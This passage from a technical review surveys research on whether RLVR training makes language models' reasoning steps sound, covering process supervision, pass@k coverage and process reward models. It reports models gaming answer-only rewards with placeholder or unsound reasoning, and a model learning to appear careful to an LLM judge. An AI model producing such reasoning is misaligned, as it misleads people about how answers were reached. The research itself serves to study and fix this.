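The traces from those tasks often contain little reasoning. For a small sudoku, the trained model restates the rules, writes "I will deduce the missing numbers", and then gives its solution without showing any deductions. A Llama model trained on another number puzzle ended up writing only "reasoning process here", the placeholder text from its prompt. The reward does not discourage this as long as the answers are right.

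The researchers suspected that the model didn't need written steps for such tasks, and tested this by training it to answer directly. The direct version was on average about five points more accurate on tasks that had ended with both low CIR and low SR, but 18 points less accurate on the other tasks. So RLVR tended to keep the steps meaningful where the model needed them to get the answer. SR fell on 63% of the tasks where accuracy rose by less than 50 points, but training reliably improved both measures where accuracy rose by more than that.

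On the most difficult MATH problems, training raised accuracy from 11% to 56%, CIR from 0.23 to 0.51 and SR from 0.23 to 0.42. But the only trained trace printed for this dataset is unsound. The problem is to find the area between y = |x| and y = 3 − |x|. The region is a square with corners at (0, 0), (1.5, 1.5), (0, 3) and (−1.5, 1.5), and its area is 4.5. The trace gives the region as a triangle with corners at (−3, 3), (3, 3) and (1.5, 1.5), the first two of which lie outside the region. That triangle's area, half of 6 × 1.5, is also 4.5, so the trace received the full reward.

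### Two ways to repair the steps

Yu and colleagues found that a small amount of imitation before RLVR greatly improved both CIR and SR. For eight tasks on which both measures had ended near zero, they first trained the small model on the reasoning, but not the final answers, in worked solutions from OpenAI's o3-mini. With 64 examples, CIR after RLVR was about 0.4 instead of 0.05, and SR was about 0.65 instead of less than 0.1. With the larger sets of examples, accuracy also rose from about 30% to between 50% and 63%. This fits the DeepMind result, where versions that began with SFT had much lower trace error than the few-shot versions trained on final answers.

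Their other remedy, which needs no examples, was to add CIR or SR to the reward, so that a trace earned more if its answer depended on its steps (CIR) or if another model could follow them (SR). Both measures rose, and accuracy stayed about the same. Because a model could satisfy SR easily by copying the question into its reasoning, they also tested a stricter version that removes paraphrases of the question, and SR still rose.

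Higher scores did not always mean better steps, though. The SR reward favors traces that are easy to follow, which does not guarantee that they are correct. One model trained with it worked out that two ways of rearranging a string of digits each take ten swaps, then concluded that the minimum is −1 "because both scenarios require the same number of swaps".

Kim, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Correct Answers from Sound Reasoning*, reward the truth of individual steps directly. They call the method *verifiable process supervision* (VPS), and they tested it mainly on chess, where a program can check most of what a player would say about a position. It works as follows:

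1. SFT on 10,000 artificial traces teaches the model a fixed layout. For each candidate move, the trace states what the move captures, whether it gives check, how play might continue and the resulting chance of winning.
2. A simple program picks these claims out of each trace that the model writes.
3. The program compares every claim with the rules of chess or with the analysis of Stockfish, a strong chess engine, and gives it a score between 0 and 1. A claimed win rate within 0.1 percentage points of Stockfish's gets full credit, one about five points off gets half, and one more than ten points off gets nothing.
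4. GRPO trains the model on the sum of a format reward, a reward for the chosen move and a weighted average of the claim scores.

During training, the weights shift towards the kinds of claim the model still gets wrong. Recognising a check soon became easy, so its weight dropped from 0.14 to 0.05. Predicting the engine's continuation stayed hard, and its weight rose to 0.24.

The table shows how often each model found the engine's best move, how far on average its stated win rates were from the engine's, and how often it chose the move rated highest in its own trace. The R1 model is a Llama model that DeepSeek trained on R1's traces.

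| Model and training | Best move found | Win-rate error | Choice matches own analysis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, SFT only | 21.2% | 31.0 points | 96.1% |
| Qwen3-8B, SFT then ordinary GRPO | 53.4% | 45.2 points | 72.1% |
| Qwen3-8B, VPS | 53.6% | 21.8 points | 97.8% |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B, SFT only | 21.5% | 34.6 points | 97.8% |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B, SFT then ordinary GRPO | 54.1% | 73.2 points | 31.2% |
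| R1-Distill-Llama-8B, VPS | 54.5% | 28.6 points | 98.5% |

Rewarding only the move made the moves much better but the analysis worse. When the claims in the analysis were also rewarded, the analysis recovered without making the moves worse, and the moves depended more on the analysis. Kim and colleagues tested this dependence by altering the stated win rates in a finished analysis. The VPS model then changed its move in 94% of positions, compared with 42% for the model trained by ordinary GRPO.

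Part of the measured damage from ordinary GRPO comes from the scoring. A trace that leaves out a win rate is scored as off by 100 points, the largest possible error. The smaller Qwen3-4B had an error of exactly 100 points after ordinary GRPO, so it must have stopped stating win rates in a readable form. Leaving out the analysis is bad for a reader, but it is a different fault from giving a false one.

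Kim and colleagues repeated the experiment on GSM8K with a tiny model, Qwen3-0.6B. This time the program checked whether each written calculation gave the stated result and whether the final answer matched the result of the steps.

| Training | Right answers | Correct calculations | Answer matches steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT only | 44.6% | 63.8% | 82.1% |
| Ordinary GRPO only | 76.0% | 68.1% | 64.7% |
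| SFT then ordinary GRPO | 76.0% | 65.8% | 62.1% |
| VPS | 76.3% | 90.5% | 88.9% |

After SFT and ordinary GRPO, the model's answer didn't match its steps on 38% of questions, although it got only 24% wrong. So if the program read the traces reliably, the model gave a right answer that didn't follow from its steps on at least 14% of all questions. The leaking boat question is an example, with 1.6 litres in the steps and an answer of 16.

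The calculations themselves improved by two points under ordinary GRPO in this test, although the researchers describe the general effect as a decline. They got worse, from 66.9% to 61.8%, when the experiment started from the base version of the model.

These checks also miss a lot. Henry's "60 − 35 = 25" is a correct calculation and the trace's answer matches its steps, so the lucky trace would pass both tests. A program can check the arithmetic, but whether 35 is the right number to subtract depends on what the question means. Chess is unusual because an engine can judge nearly every claim.

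Where no such program exists, a developer could ask a language model to judge the steps. Kim and colleagues tried this on chess, using GPT-4o-mini to provide the reward. Two other models rated traces from the judge-trained model and from VPS on a five-point scale, and both gave VPS higher scores, 3.4 to 2.2 and 3.5 to 2.6. The judge-trained model had learned to think out loud, presumably because self-questioning looks like careful reasoning.

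### Evidence from stronger models

No one seems to have repeated the DeepMind comparison with current reasoning models. Neither of the two 2026 papers uses a scorer to rank candidates, and both use automatic measures on small models. The evidence on stronger models is scattered, and most of it concerns either how often the problem occurs or how well selection deals with it.

Larger models still sometimes reach right answers through unsound reasoning. *Curing Miracle Steps in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards* (2025) tested leading models of the time on 32 questions that a baseline model had answered correctly at least once in 32 attempts, but only through unsound reasoning. GPT-5-thinking answered 29 correctly, and 4 of those traces were unsound. The counts were 8 of 27 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 11 of 26 for Claude 4 Sonnet with thinking enabled, and 12 of 25 for o4-mini. Between 14%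 and 48% of each model's correct answers therefore had unsound traces, but the questions were chosen to provoke them, so the rates on ordinary questions are likely to be much lower.

Rates from different studies are hard to compare because researchers define errors differently. The DeepMind markers looked for steps that were false or that the solver would have to undo. The markers in *Examining False Positives under Inference Scaling for Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) could overlook small slips that didn't affect the answer, but they also rejected traces that skipped an essential step, so a terse but accurate solution could pass the DeepMind check and fail theirs.

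The same difficulty arises in evaluating a scorer. If a process reward model (PRM) gives a low score to a trace with a right answer, an evaluation based on final answers counts that score as a mistake. *Scaling Evaluation-time Compute with Reasoning Models as Evaluators* (2025) reports a manual review of 90 such cases from a 7-billion-parameter model that checked solutions step by step. In 44% of them, the step the model flagged was in fact wrong. Evaluating a PRM by final answers can therefore make it look considerably worse than it is.

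Mathematical proofs avoid some of this trouble because they have no separate final answer to get right by luck, so a human grader who accepts a proof is accepting its steps. In *The Open Proof Corpus* (2025), o4-mini wrote eight proofs for each problem and then judged them, either by scoring each from 0 to 7 or by comparing them in pairs over several rounds of a Swiss tournament. On 134 problems, the tournament improved accuracy by 17%. This is the closest thing to a modern test, and it shows that selection finds sound traces even when the selector is no stronger than the writer.

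The kind of score used to select proofs matters too. For *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs* (2025), three experts graded 464 proofs by OpenAI's o3, 16 for each of 29 problems. A selector that combined several graded scores did nearly as well as one that always picked the proof with the best human grade. Selectors that only judged proofs right or wrong did much worse, probably because they can't rank two proofs that both pass or both fail.

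These tests are small, often too small for finer comparisons between selectors. *Scaling Generative Verifiers For Natural Language Mathematical Proof Verification And Selection* (2025) compares judging proofs one at a time with a pairwise tournament and finds no clear winner. One of its two benchmarks has only 29 problems, so one problem changes the result by more than three percentage points.

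## Whether training solves problems that repeated sampling does not

A selector can return only a trace that the model has sampled, so it cannot help with problems that the base model would not solve in any practical number of attempts. Training might let a model solve such problems, or it might only make rare correct traces common. In the second case, a good enough selector could find the same traces in the base model's output. The trained model might even stop producing some of them.

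### How pass@k curves can cross

Suppose a base model has a 5% chance of solving each question in a benchmark. After training, its chance is 60% on 70% of the questions and zero on the rest.

| Samples per question | Coverage, base model | Coverage, trained model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 42% |
| 10 | 40% | 70% |
| 23 | 69% | 70% |
| 24 | 71% | 70% |
| 100 | 99% | 70% |

The trained model is eight times as accurate on a single attempt, yet from 24 samples onwards the base model covers more questions.

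The reweighting formula for reinforcement learning raises the chance of a right answer on every question the base model sometimes gets right, so if training makes a question harder, the cause must be that the model uses the same weights for every question. *There Is No Free Lunch in RLVR* (Liu, 2026) describes this with a model that has a fixed set of strategies and uses them in the same proportions on all questions. Suppose one strategy always solves 80% of the questions and never the rest, while a second always solves only the other 20%. A base model that picks each strategy half the time has a pass@1 of 50% and a pass@10 of 99.9%. If training makes it pick the first strategy 99% of the time, pass@1 rises to 79% and pass@10 falls to 82%.

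Liu proves that when each strategy is the only one that works on some questions, any change in the mix of strategies that raises pass@1 makes some question harder. The curves must cross if the hardest questions also get harder. Liu concludes that reinforcement learning "cannot widen the reasoning frontier", but this depends heavily on the theorem's assumptions. It assumes that the model can't match its strategy to the question, which Krishnamurthy and colleagues' small model did learn to do, and that it can't get better at carrying a strategy out. The theorem explains how a model can lose problems through training, but a real model may avoid that loss.

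### What happened in real models

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) made the crossing curves widely known in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, and power sampling builds on the same idea. They compared base models with versions that other groups had trained by RLVR. In mathematics, they tested Qwen2.5 models with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters and Llama-3.1-8B on six benchmarks, drawing 128 samples per question on the easier ones and up to 1,024 on the harder ones. The harder benchmarks included AIME24, the 30 problems of the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination, whose answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999.

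The trained models were ahead with one or a few samples, but the base models caught up with tens or hundreds. On Minerva, a set of science and mathematics questions, the 32-billion-parameter base model led by about nine points at 128 samples. Oat-Zero-7B and DAPO-32B, two RLVR models known for their AIME results, started nearly 30 points ahead on AIME24 but fell behind as the number of samples grew.

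Lists of individual problems show the same pattern. The 7-billion-parameter base model solved 23 of the AIME24 problems at least once, and its trained version solved 19, all of them among the 23. On a subset of LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems, a model solved 23 problems before RLVR and 20 after it, including only one that it had not solved before. Differences of one or two problems mean little, because a problem solved once in a thousand samples could easily go unsolved in the next thousand.

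Yue and colleagues also trained Qwen2.5-7B themselves, using GRPO on 2,000 olympiad-level problems from Omni-MATH, and tracked both measures during training. The table shows the results as percentages, and the new problems are 821 others from Omni-MATH.

| Training steps | pass@1, training problems | pass@256, training problems | pass@1, new problems | pass@256, new problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
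| 0 | 9.9 | 67.2 | 10.2 | 69.1 |
| 150 | 26.1 | 66.3 | 25.1 | 68.3 |
| 300 | 33.6 | 65.3 | 27.1 | 66.6 |
| 450 | 42.5 | 64.3 | 28.3 | 63.9 |

Most of the benefit on new problems came in the first 150 steps, with almost no loss of coverage. The next 300 steps raised pass@1 by three points and lowered pass@256 by more than four. The paper's claim that base models consistently win at large k is too strong for its own figures. All six reinforcement learning algorithms tested ended slightly above the base model on MATH500 at 256 samples, and three (PPO, RLOO and Reinforce++) were also ahead on the new Omni-MATH problems, by at most 0.6 points. The loss of coverage looks more like a result of long training on a narrow set of problems than an immediate effect of RLVR.

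The paper also argues that the trained model's traces are ones the base model would write anyway. For two AIME24 problems, the base model assigned the trained model's traces a per-token probability as high as that of its own more typical traces. But this doesn't measure how often the base model would write a correct trace, and two problems are very few.

Yue and colleagues don't think all training is limited in this way. A 7-billion-parameter model that DeepSeek trained to imitate R1's traces had clearly higher coverage than its base model at every number of samples. A stronger teacher can supply solutions the student would never have sampled. The dispute is about reinforcement learning, where the model learns from its own attempts.

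### How many of the base model's answers are lucky

With hundreds of attempts, a model can reach a right answer without solving the problem. AIME answers are integers from 0 to 999, so 1,024 random guesses will include the right one 64% of the time. A language model can do better than random guessing by narrowing the range.

Yue and colleagues checked for this problem by reading traces by hand. On GSM8K, the base model answered 25 questions correctly in some samples, but in fewer than 5% of them. For 24 of those questions, at least one trace was sound. For the trained model, the count was 23 of 25. On AIME24, after they removed problems that seemed easy to guess and set aside one unclear case, the base model had a sound trace for five of six such problems and the trained model for four of six. This is decent evidence that the base model's coverage isn't mostly luck, though the AIME check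 is tiny.

The checking may also have been slightly lenient. One AIME24 problem asks how many of a town's 900 residents own all four of certain items, and the paper presents a base-model trace for it as correct. The trace uses a valid formula, but it adds 195, 367, 562 and 900 to get 1,924 instead of 2,024, and 437 and 468 to get 805 instead of 905. The two errors cancel when it subtracts one sum from the other, so it still reaches the right answer, 73.

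*Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (Wen, Liu and colleagues, 2025) argues that base models catch up with trained ones under repeated sampling because they sometimes reach correct answers through faulty reasoning. In one example, the problem describes a rhombus with its corners on a hyperbola and its diagonals crossing at the origin. The base model treats the rhombus as a square, which it needn't be, and places the crossing point at (a/2, a/2). It still reaches the right answer, 480.

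They propose a stricter measure, *CoT-Pass@K*, where "CoT" stands for chain of thought, meaning the written steps. It is the probability that at least one of K candidates has both a right answer and sound steps. If D of N sampled traces meet both conditions, the estimate for one question is

CoT-Pass@K = 1 − (N − D choose K) / (N choose K).

This is the usual pass@k formula with D in place of the number of right answers. In the earlier example, two of the ten traces had right answers, and pass@5 was 78%. If only one of those two traces is sound, CoT-Pass@5 is 50%.

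Wen and colleagues compared DAPO-Qwen-32B with its base model, Qwen2.5-32B, at up to 1,024 samples. The base model caught up on ordinary pass@k, as in Yue and colleagues' study, but the trained model stayed well ahead on CoT-Pass@K at every K on the 2024 and 2025 AIME problems. The 2025 result is stronger evidence because those problems appeared after the base model's training data ended. On MATH500 and the AMC23 competition set, the base model soon found sound solutions and the gap was small. Training brought no improvement on Minerva. Wen and colleagues attributed this to Minerva's many physics questions and free-form answers, since DAPO's training used only mathematics problems with whole-number answers.

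They also offer a proof that GRPO favours sound reasoning even though it rewards only answers. If sound traces reach the right answer more often than unsound ones, they earn more reward on average, so their probability rises. Suppose half of a model's traces are sound, and 90% of the sound ones and 20% of the others reach the right answer. If a right answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0, the average reward is 0.55, with sound traces averaging 0.9 and unsound ones 0.2. The proof is convincing, but it doesn't settle whether training lets a model solve new problems, because GRPO has no sound traces to reinforce where the model never writes one.

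### How far to trust the judge

There were too many traces for people to read, so Wen and colleagues had an 8-billion-parameter model, DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B, judge the steps. It judged each trace three times, and they report separate results for traces it approved at least once, at least twice, and all three times. If a judge wrongly approves 20% of unsound traces and its mistakes are independent, it approves an unsound trace all three times only 0.8% of the time. The real rate is probably higher, because a model that overlooks an error once is likely to overlook it again.

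Taşaltı, Hüdaverdi and Semedo (2026), in *Does CoT-Pass@k Really Check the CoT?*, tested this judge on 720 solutions with correct final answers, written by two newer models. A program damaged copies of each solution in controlled ways. The judge accepted 90% of the untouched solutions and 92% of the copies with one number changed in the middle. It also accepted most copies with a wrong final answer. Two larger judges detected wrong final answers much more often, but were no better at detecting a changed number.

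So CoT-Pass@K doesn't guarantee that every step is right. But the audit weakens the original comparison less than it might seem to, because the damaged solutions were otherwise good, and a single changed number is harder to spot than a rhombus treated as a square. Using one of the larger judges, Taşaltı and colleagues still found that requiring sound steps lowered coverage by an average of 19.7 points for Qwen2.5 models, the family Wen and colleagues studied, but by only 4.1 points for newer models.

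A judge that misses errors equally in both models' traces would tend to hide a difference between them. The greater risk is that the judge is biased toward one model's style. This judge's instructions count missing steps as errors. It rejected one base-model solution on MATH500 for finding a value of 1/4 and calling it the maximum without proving that no larger value is possible. That objection is fair, but it will apply more often to a base model that writes brief solutions than to a trained model that writes out every step. Some of the AIME gap may therefore reflect how fully each model writes out its solutions.

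Lucky answers are less of a concern in programming than in mathematics, because a program rarely passes a full set of unit tests by chance. Yue and colleagues found the same crossing curves in both, which is hard to explain by luck. However, Wen and colleagues cite another RLVR model, AceReason-Nemotron, whose developers reported that it stayed ahead of its starting model on LiveCodeBench at up to 1,024 samples.

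### Attempts to reach new problems

Ordinary GRPO learns nothing from a question when every answer in the group is wrong, and these are the questions a model would have to learn from to extend its coverage. Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, designed a training programme around this problem. Each of its three rounds works as follows:

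1. The model makes up to 256 attempts at each training problem, and the researchers sort the problems by how many attempts the first right answer took.
2. They choose between 20 and 43 problems that took more than 32 attempts or stayed unsolved. A teacher model writes worked solutions to these, and the model learns from them by SFT.
3. GRPO then trains the model on a range of difficulty that includes hard problems and, usually, enough solvable ones to give a useful reward.

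The table shows pass@256 in per cent, averaged over AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and MATH500.

| Starting model | Before training | Ordinary RLVR | Curriculum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 65.1 | 66.3 | 73.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 53.6 | 48.6 | 64.6 |
| Qwen3-8B | 42.4 | 56.6 | 59.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 49.0 | 34.0 | 56.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B | 35.0 | 36.9 | 40.8 |

Coverage rose by 9.8 points on average with the curriculum and fell by half a point with ordinary RLVR. Counted across all five models, 538 test problems were unsolved before training. The curriculum models solved 226 of these but failed to solve 38 that the starting models had solved.

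This is the most direct claim that training can extend coverage, but the experiment doesn't show that reinforcement learning caused the gain. Training on the teacher's solutions involves a small amount of imitation, which Yue and colleagues had already found can extend coverage. No model in the experiment received the teacher's solutions without reinforcement learning, so the two effects can't be separated.

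The budget of 256 samples is also fairly small for a claim about what a model can't do. A problem with a 0.2% success rate per attempt has a 60% chance of staying unsolved through 256 attempts, but an 87% chance of being solved within 1,024. For some of the 226 problems, training may have only raised the success rate from very low to low. Nobody checked the reasoning steps, so some correct answers could be lucky guesses. On an AIME problem, 256 random guesses have a 23% chance of including the right answer.

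The starting scores are suspiciously low as well. Qwen2.5-7B starts at 17.7% on MATH500 with one sample, while Yue and colleagues report 34.5% and Karan and Du report 49.8%. The DeepSeek model, which also served as the judge for CoT-Pass@K, starts at 15.2%. Traces that break off early or give answers in the wrong form could explain this, in which case part of the gain comes from learning to finish and format an answer. Some of the figures are also inconsistent. In the main results, the trained Qwen2.5-7B scores 63.9% on MATH500 with one sample, but in the detailed curves it scores 46.1% with one sample and 63.9% with two.

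*Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) tracked individual problems through standard RLVR, which uses no teacher. The model began solving some problems that the base model hadn't solved in 256 samples but stopped solving others, and the losses increasingly offset the gains as training continued. When the researchers restricted updates to problems with no successes in eight samples, pass@256 rose above the base model's on both benchmarks. Updates on problems that the model already solved more often could lower pass@256. If this holds up, total coverage hides real gains, and the choice of training problems determines whether it rises or falls.

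It is less clear whether longer training helps. Wen and colleagues describe a longer RLVR run called ProRL. Its developers reported new reasoning patterns but also some loss of coverage, as measured by pass@k. They suspected that earlier experiments had stopped too soon and were limited to one subject. More training steps reduced coverage in Yue and colleagues' run, but that run was limited to one subject. Because RLVR is expensive, most published comparisons use models of at most 32 billion parameters, so they provide little evidence about the largest models.

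A survey, *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), describes a rough consensus that reinforcement learning mostly sharpens what a model can already do, but may unlock new behaviour on problems just beyond its reach. The evidence here fits that consensus. *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026) more strongly supports the sharpening view, reporting that RLVR changes a model's outputs without changing how the model represents arithmetic errors internally. That is a narrower question, though, than which problems the model can solve.

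### Coverage is useful only if a selector can find it

Yue and colleagues use pass@k to measure which problems a model can solve given many attempts, and they don't claim that it measures practical usefulness. Computing it requires the answer key. On the new Omni-MATH problems, the base model produced at least one correct answer for 69.1% of problems with 256 samples each, while the trained model solved 28.3% with one sample each. To match the trained model, a selector would need to pick a correct answer on 41% of the problems for which the base model produced one.

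The problems that a model tends to stop solving after training are also hard for a selector. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) concludes that RLVR helps when the model's most common answer is right, and does harm when the model produces the right answer but gives a wrong one more often. Majority voting fails in the second case, so selecting the right answer requires a scorer that recognises good traces.

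That scorer has to be very accurate. If the base model that solves every question 5% of the time generates 100 candidates, about 5 are right and 95 are wrong. If a scorer approves every right trace and 10% of the wrong ones, the system has 5 right traces and 9 or 10 wrong ones to choose from. Returning one of these at random gives a right answer about 34% of the time, compared with 42% for a single trace from the trained model. To beat 42%, the scorer would have to approve fewer than about 7% of the wrong traces. If the trained model also gets 100 candidates and the same scorer, the base model does better only if the scorer approves fewer than about 2.4% of wrong traces. A proof checker or a thorough set of unit tests can be that strict. The judge used for CoT-Pass@K accepted most of the wrong answers in the audit, although those were unusually hard to catch because sound reasoning came before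 them.

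## Whether selection can correct an error made earlier in the trace

Choosing among finished traces can avoid an error but can't stop or repair it, though people call all three "correction". One trace for Henry's bike trip puts the second stop at mile 35 instead of mile 45. A system avoids this error if it discards the trace and returns another one without the mistake. It stops the error if it rejects the bad step as soon as the model has written it and chooses a different one, before anything builds on it. The model repairs the error if it carries on, writes that the last 15 miles come after the second stop, and moves the stop to mile 45.

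### What choosing among finished traces can't fix

Selection can avoid an error only if at least one candidate doesn't contain it. Suppose a model misreads the same fifth of the questions in every sample. Apart from lucky answers, at most 80% of the questions will then have a correct candidate, whether the system draws 16 candidates or 16,000, and no selector can raise final accuracy above that. If the model instead reads those questions correctly in one sample out of ten, 16 candidates will include at least one correct reading 81% of the time. A majority vote would usually still return an answer based on the misreading, so the system needs a scorer that reads the question correctly.

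Sampling more continuations of a flawed trace is often a poor use of computation. Suppose a trace goes wrong halfway through, and a continuation from that point reaches the right answer 2% of the time. Sixteen continuations then include a right answer 28% of the time. If a fresh trace is right 10% of the time, sixteen fresh traces include a right answer 81% of the time. The fresh traces take twice as much computation, because each continuation covers only the second half, but even 32 continuations would succeed only 48% of the time. For the same amount of computation, starting over is better whenever a fresh trace is right more than about 4% of the time.

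A system that knows where a trace went wrong can improve on a fresh trace by keeping the steps before the error and resampling the rest. If a model gets each step of a ten-step problem right 90% of the time, a fresh trace is sound 35% of the time. When the first error is at step 9, keeping the first eight steps raises that to 81%. When it is at step 2, keeping the first step raises it only to 39%. Karan and Du's power sampler also rewrites traces from a point partway through, but it picks that point at random. If a system cuts the trace after the error, every continuation includes the wrong step.

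### Choosing one step at a time

*Step-level selection* happens while the model is still writing the trace. The model writes several possible next steps, a PRM scores them, and the system adds the highest-scoring one to the trace and repeats. Uesato and colleagues generated some of their expert-iteration traces this way.

*Beam search* keeps several unfinished traces instead of one. With a width of 4 and eight possible next steps for each trace, the system scores 32 extended traces, keeps the best four and repeats until the traces are finished. Step-level selection as described above is beam search with a width of 1.

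The width matters when the scorer makes a mistake. With a width of 1, the system can't remove a wrong step once it has accepted it, because every later candidate continues from that step. Even if the PRM gives every next step a low score, the system adds the highest-scoring one. With a width of 4, the system may also have kept a trace without the wrong step, and it can select that trace later if the scorer then ranks it higher. This protection is weaker when many of the kept traces share a beginning, as happened with Power-SMC.

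Small scoring errors also compound over a long trace. Suppose the model gets each step right 95% of the time, and the system resamples each step until the PRM accepts one. If the PRM accepts every right step and a share f of the wrong ones, an accepted step is right with probability

0.95 / (0.95 + 0.05 · f).

| Wrong steps accepted (f) | Accepted steps that are right | Sound 100-step traces |
|---|---|---|
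| 100% (no scorer) | 95.0% | 0.6% |
| 79% | 96.0% | 1.7% |
| 20% | 99.0% | 35% |
| 2% | 99.9% | 90% |

If the chosen step is right 96% of the time, only 1.7% of 100-step traces are sound. For most traces to be sound, the PRM has to reject nearly every wrong step. Rejecting some right steps as well does less harm, because the chosen step's accuracy depends on the ratio between the rates at which the PRM accepts right and wrong steps. A PRM that accepts half of the right steps and 10% of the wrong ones gives the same result as the 20% row, but needs more samples.

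In early experiments, Uesato and colleagues found that reranking after each step raised final-answer error by 1–2% compared with reranking whole solutions. They don't explain why, but GSM8K solutions are only about five steps long, so errors have few chances to compound. Reranking whole solutions also has the small advantage of leaving many final answers for a score-weighted vote. The result is a reason not to assume that earlier checks are better, though it is weak evidence about traces of 100 steps.

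The type of scorer determines whether step-level selection can favour a correction. A good ORM would give a high score to a step that fixes an earlier mistake, because the fix makes the trace more likely to reach the right answer. The labels for Uesato and colleagues' PRM count every step after the first major mistake as incorrect, even one that fixes it. A PRM trained on these labels helps to keep errors out, but it doesn't help to select traces that recover from them.

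### How well scorers find the first wrong step

Cutting a trace back and choosing step by step both depend on recognising the first wrong step. *ProcessBench* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) is the standard test of this ability. It contains 3,400 solutions that twelve open models wrote to problems from four mathematics datasets. People with doctoral-level mathematical expertise marked the earliest error in each solution, or marked the solution as sound. The researchers discarded about 30% of the solutions because fewer than three annotators agreed.

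One problem asks for the n between 0 and 180 for which cos n° = cos 568°. The model correctly reduces 568° to 208°, then applies the false identity cos θ = cos(180° − θ), which lacks a minus sign. It then replaces cos(−28°) with cos 28°, which is valid but no longer useful, since the right answer is 152. The annotators marked only the first error because it is debatable whether a valid deduction from a false statement, like this last step, counts as correct.

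The table shows each scorer's F1 score, the harmonic mean of its accuracy on flawed solutions and its accuracy on sound ones. To get credit on a flawed solution, the scorer has to identify the step that contains the error.

| Scorer | GSM8K | MATH | OlympiadBench | Omni-MATH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Math-Shepherd, 7B PRM | 47.9 | 29.5 | 24.8 | 23.8 |
| Skywork, 7B PRM | 70.8 | 53.6 | 22.9 | 21.0 |
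| 7B PRM trained on human labels | 68.2 | 62.6 | 50.7 | 44.3 |
| GPT-4o, prompted | 79.2 | 63.6 | 51.4 | 53.5 |
| QwQ-32B-Preview, prompted | 88.0 | 78.7 | 57.8 | 61.3 |
| o1-mini, prompted | 93.2 | 88.9 | 87.2 | 82.4 |

Math-Shepherd was trained on labels generated automatically from continuations of each step. These labels depend on which model writes the continuations, and they count a trace that reaches the right answer despite a mistake as evidence that a step is good. Such traces are common on hard problems. Among the ProcessBench solutions with right answers, 3.5% contained a wrong step on GSM8K, compared with 51.8% on Omni-MATH. The PRM trained on Lightman and colleagues' human labels did much better than Math-Shepherd on the harder datasets. The prompted reasoning models did best, probably because they write out an analysis before judging the steps.

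Human labels and reasoning models have since become more common in this work, but good step labels still matter. *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026) compared PRMs on ProcessBench. Qwen2.5-Math-PRM, which had additional large-scale step supervision, performed best overall, while a PRM trained on pseudo-labels scored very low.

Many of the errors in ProcessBench come early, typically within the first four steps on GSM8K and MATH and the first six on the other two datasets. The flawed solutions average between five and nine steps. For such short solutions, resuming from the last correct step often saves few steps compared with starting over.

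#### Judging a step before the next one exists

ProcessBench gives a prompted model the whole solution, but a step-level selector has to judge each step before the next one exists. *Dyve* (Zhong, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested models in a setting closer to the selector's by revealing the steps in order. On GSM8K, GPT-4o's F1 was 61.9 and QwQ-32B-Preview's was 62.3, both lower than in ProcessBench. The missing later steps may explain only part of the drop, because the two studies also used different prompts and ProcessBench took a majority of eight verdicts from QwQ.

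Dyve is a 14-billion-parameter verifier that stops at the first step it rejects. It approves clearly correct steps with a single token and writes an analysis of doubtful ones. Its F1 was 68.5 on GSM8K and 47.2 on Omni-MATH. Its training shows how noisy automatic labels are. Zhong and colleagues started with about 1.2 million automatically labelled traces and removed about half of them after another model, DeepSeek V3, checked where each first error was. For the model underlying Dyve, this filtering raised F1 on MATH from 34.7 to 56.0.

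A scorer can also detect a real error but attribute it to the wrong step. "He rode 15 more miles to the second stop" is plausible by itself. If a later step leaves Henry with 25 miles to go from there, it contradicts the question, where the stop is 15 miles before the end. A checker working forwards might reject that later step, and a system that cut the trace there would keep the earlier error.

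Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *The Error You See Is Not the Error You Made*, designed a method called PRO for tracing such errors to their origin. It uses a prompted language model and needs no training:

1. For each step, the model checks whether the step follows from the question and the earlier steps, and whether the next step can follow from it.
2. If the step passes the first check but fails the second, the model splits it and the next step into smaller ones and checks again.
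3. The model proposes up to five steps where the error may have started, rewrites each one and checks whether the rewrite removes the inconsistency. It then picks the likeliest origin.

On the GSM8K part of ProcessBench, PRO found the first error in 68% to 81% of flawed traces, depending on the underlying model. It beat the best of three other methods with two of the four models and matched it with the other two. The largest gain was about six points, with Qwen2.5-72B, but PRO also raised more false alarms with that model, accepting 91% of sound traces compared with 97% for a method that only checks forwards.

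The advantage was clearer on an arithmetic task in which the researchers could make the chains deeper. PRO scored 98% at the smallest size, compared with 99% for the forward-only method, and 57% at the largest, compared with 47%. So looking at later steps helps more as chains get longer, but accuracy still falls steeply. On medical traces with planted errors, PRO found where the error began at most 42% of the time.

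#### Training a scorer on errors with a known position

Chi and Wang (2026), in *Verifiable Counterfactual Supervision for Process Reward Models*, avoid the labelling problem by creating the errors themselves. They build a correct chain of logical deductions, change one step, and recompute every later step as if the changed one were true. For example, if exactly one of two statements is true and the first is false, the second must be true. The altered step concludes that the second is false. For most error types, a program confirms that the altered conclusion doesn't follow from the earlier steps. A language model then turns both chains into ordinary prose.

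They trained PRMs on 20,000 such examples and used them to pick the best of eight traces on seven logical reasoning benchmarks. With candidates from Qwen2.5-7B, the trained PRM averaged 61.5% accuracy, compared with 56.7% for the untrained model as scorer and 54.0% for a majority vote. At least one candidate was right 80.0% of the time, and the trained PRM picked a right one in about 77% of those cases.

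With candidates from Llama-3.1-8B, the PRM raised the average from 52.8% to 59.1%. Chi and Wang also report that it beat majority voting, which they say averaged 57.4%, but the voting scores they list for the seven benchmarks average 60.9%. One of those scores is higher than the share of questions with any correct candidate, which is impossible, so the Llama comparison with voting is unreliable.

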